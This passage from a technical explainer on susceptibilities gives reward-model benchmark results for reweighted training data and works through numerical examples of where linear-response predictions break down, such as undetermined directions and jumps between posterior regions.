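| Test | Original data | Three quantities | Fifteen quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

The first version made the model less dependent on style but no more accurate overall, and it did badly on harmless requests in the safety category. The researchers traced most of the poor performance on harmless requests to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this with an ablation. The second version improved overall accuracy on RM-Bench, the benchmark that supplied the target, but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2. Weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in versions with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters,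 which suggests that the weights partly reflect the data and not just one network.

### Where the linear response fails

A susceptibility describes what a learner would learn from slightly different data. Testing a fixed network on the same mixture is a simpler problem, because its loss is exactly (1 − h) · L(w*) + h · L′(w*), where L′ is the expected loss on q′. In the line example, drawing 1% of the test data from the new distribution raises the average loss of a learner with slope 1 by about 0.045 and leaves its slope unchanged. If the learner is retrained on that mixture, the susceptibility predicts a slope of about 1.09.

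Even for retraining, susceptibilities predict the effects only indirectly. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) notes that a susceptibility is an average over a posterior around the current weights, not a measurement of what happens when training continues. The patterning experiments extrapolate further, since they use responses measured in a trained network to choose data for a new run that starts from random weights. This has worked in some runs, but the derivation does not guarantee it.

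If the original data leave something undetermined, the linear formula may be accurate only for extremely small changes to the data. In the two-weight regression trained only on x₁ = x₂, the difference v = w₁ − w₂ keeps its prior mean of 0, although its true value is 1. Mixing in the input (1, −1) initially changes the average of v at a rate of 2n, where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the formula predicts that replacing a single example with this input moves the average to 2, but the exact answer is 0.67.

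The formula can also fail when the posterior moves between regions. The earlier regions A and B are equally probable near n = 36,800. Suppose B's advantage in loss is 0.1 larger on the new data than on the old. Replacing 0.1% of the data then raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.98, but the linear formula gives an impossible 1.42. A very large response can still be a sign that a transition is near. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) similarly uses the response to temperature to detect changes in the structure of the posterior.

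With 10,000 examples, the odds against B are e^222 to 1, so the same formula predicts practically no response. Yet B becomes the more probable region once the new data make up more than about 22% of the total. A sampler that starts in A and stays nearby never visits B, so a local estimate misses the switch at either sample size.
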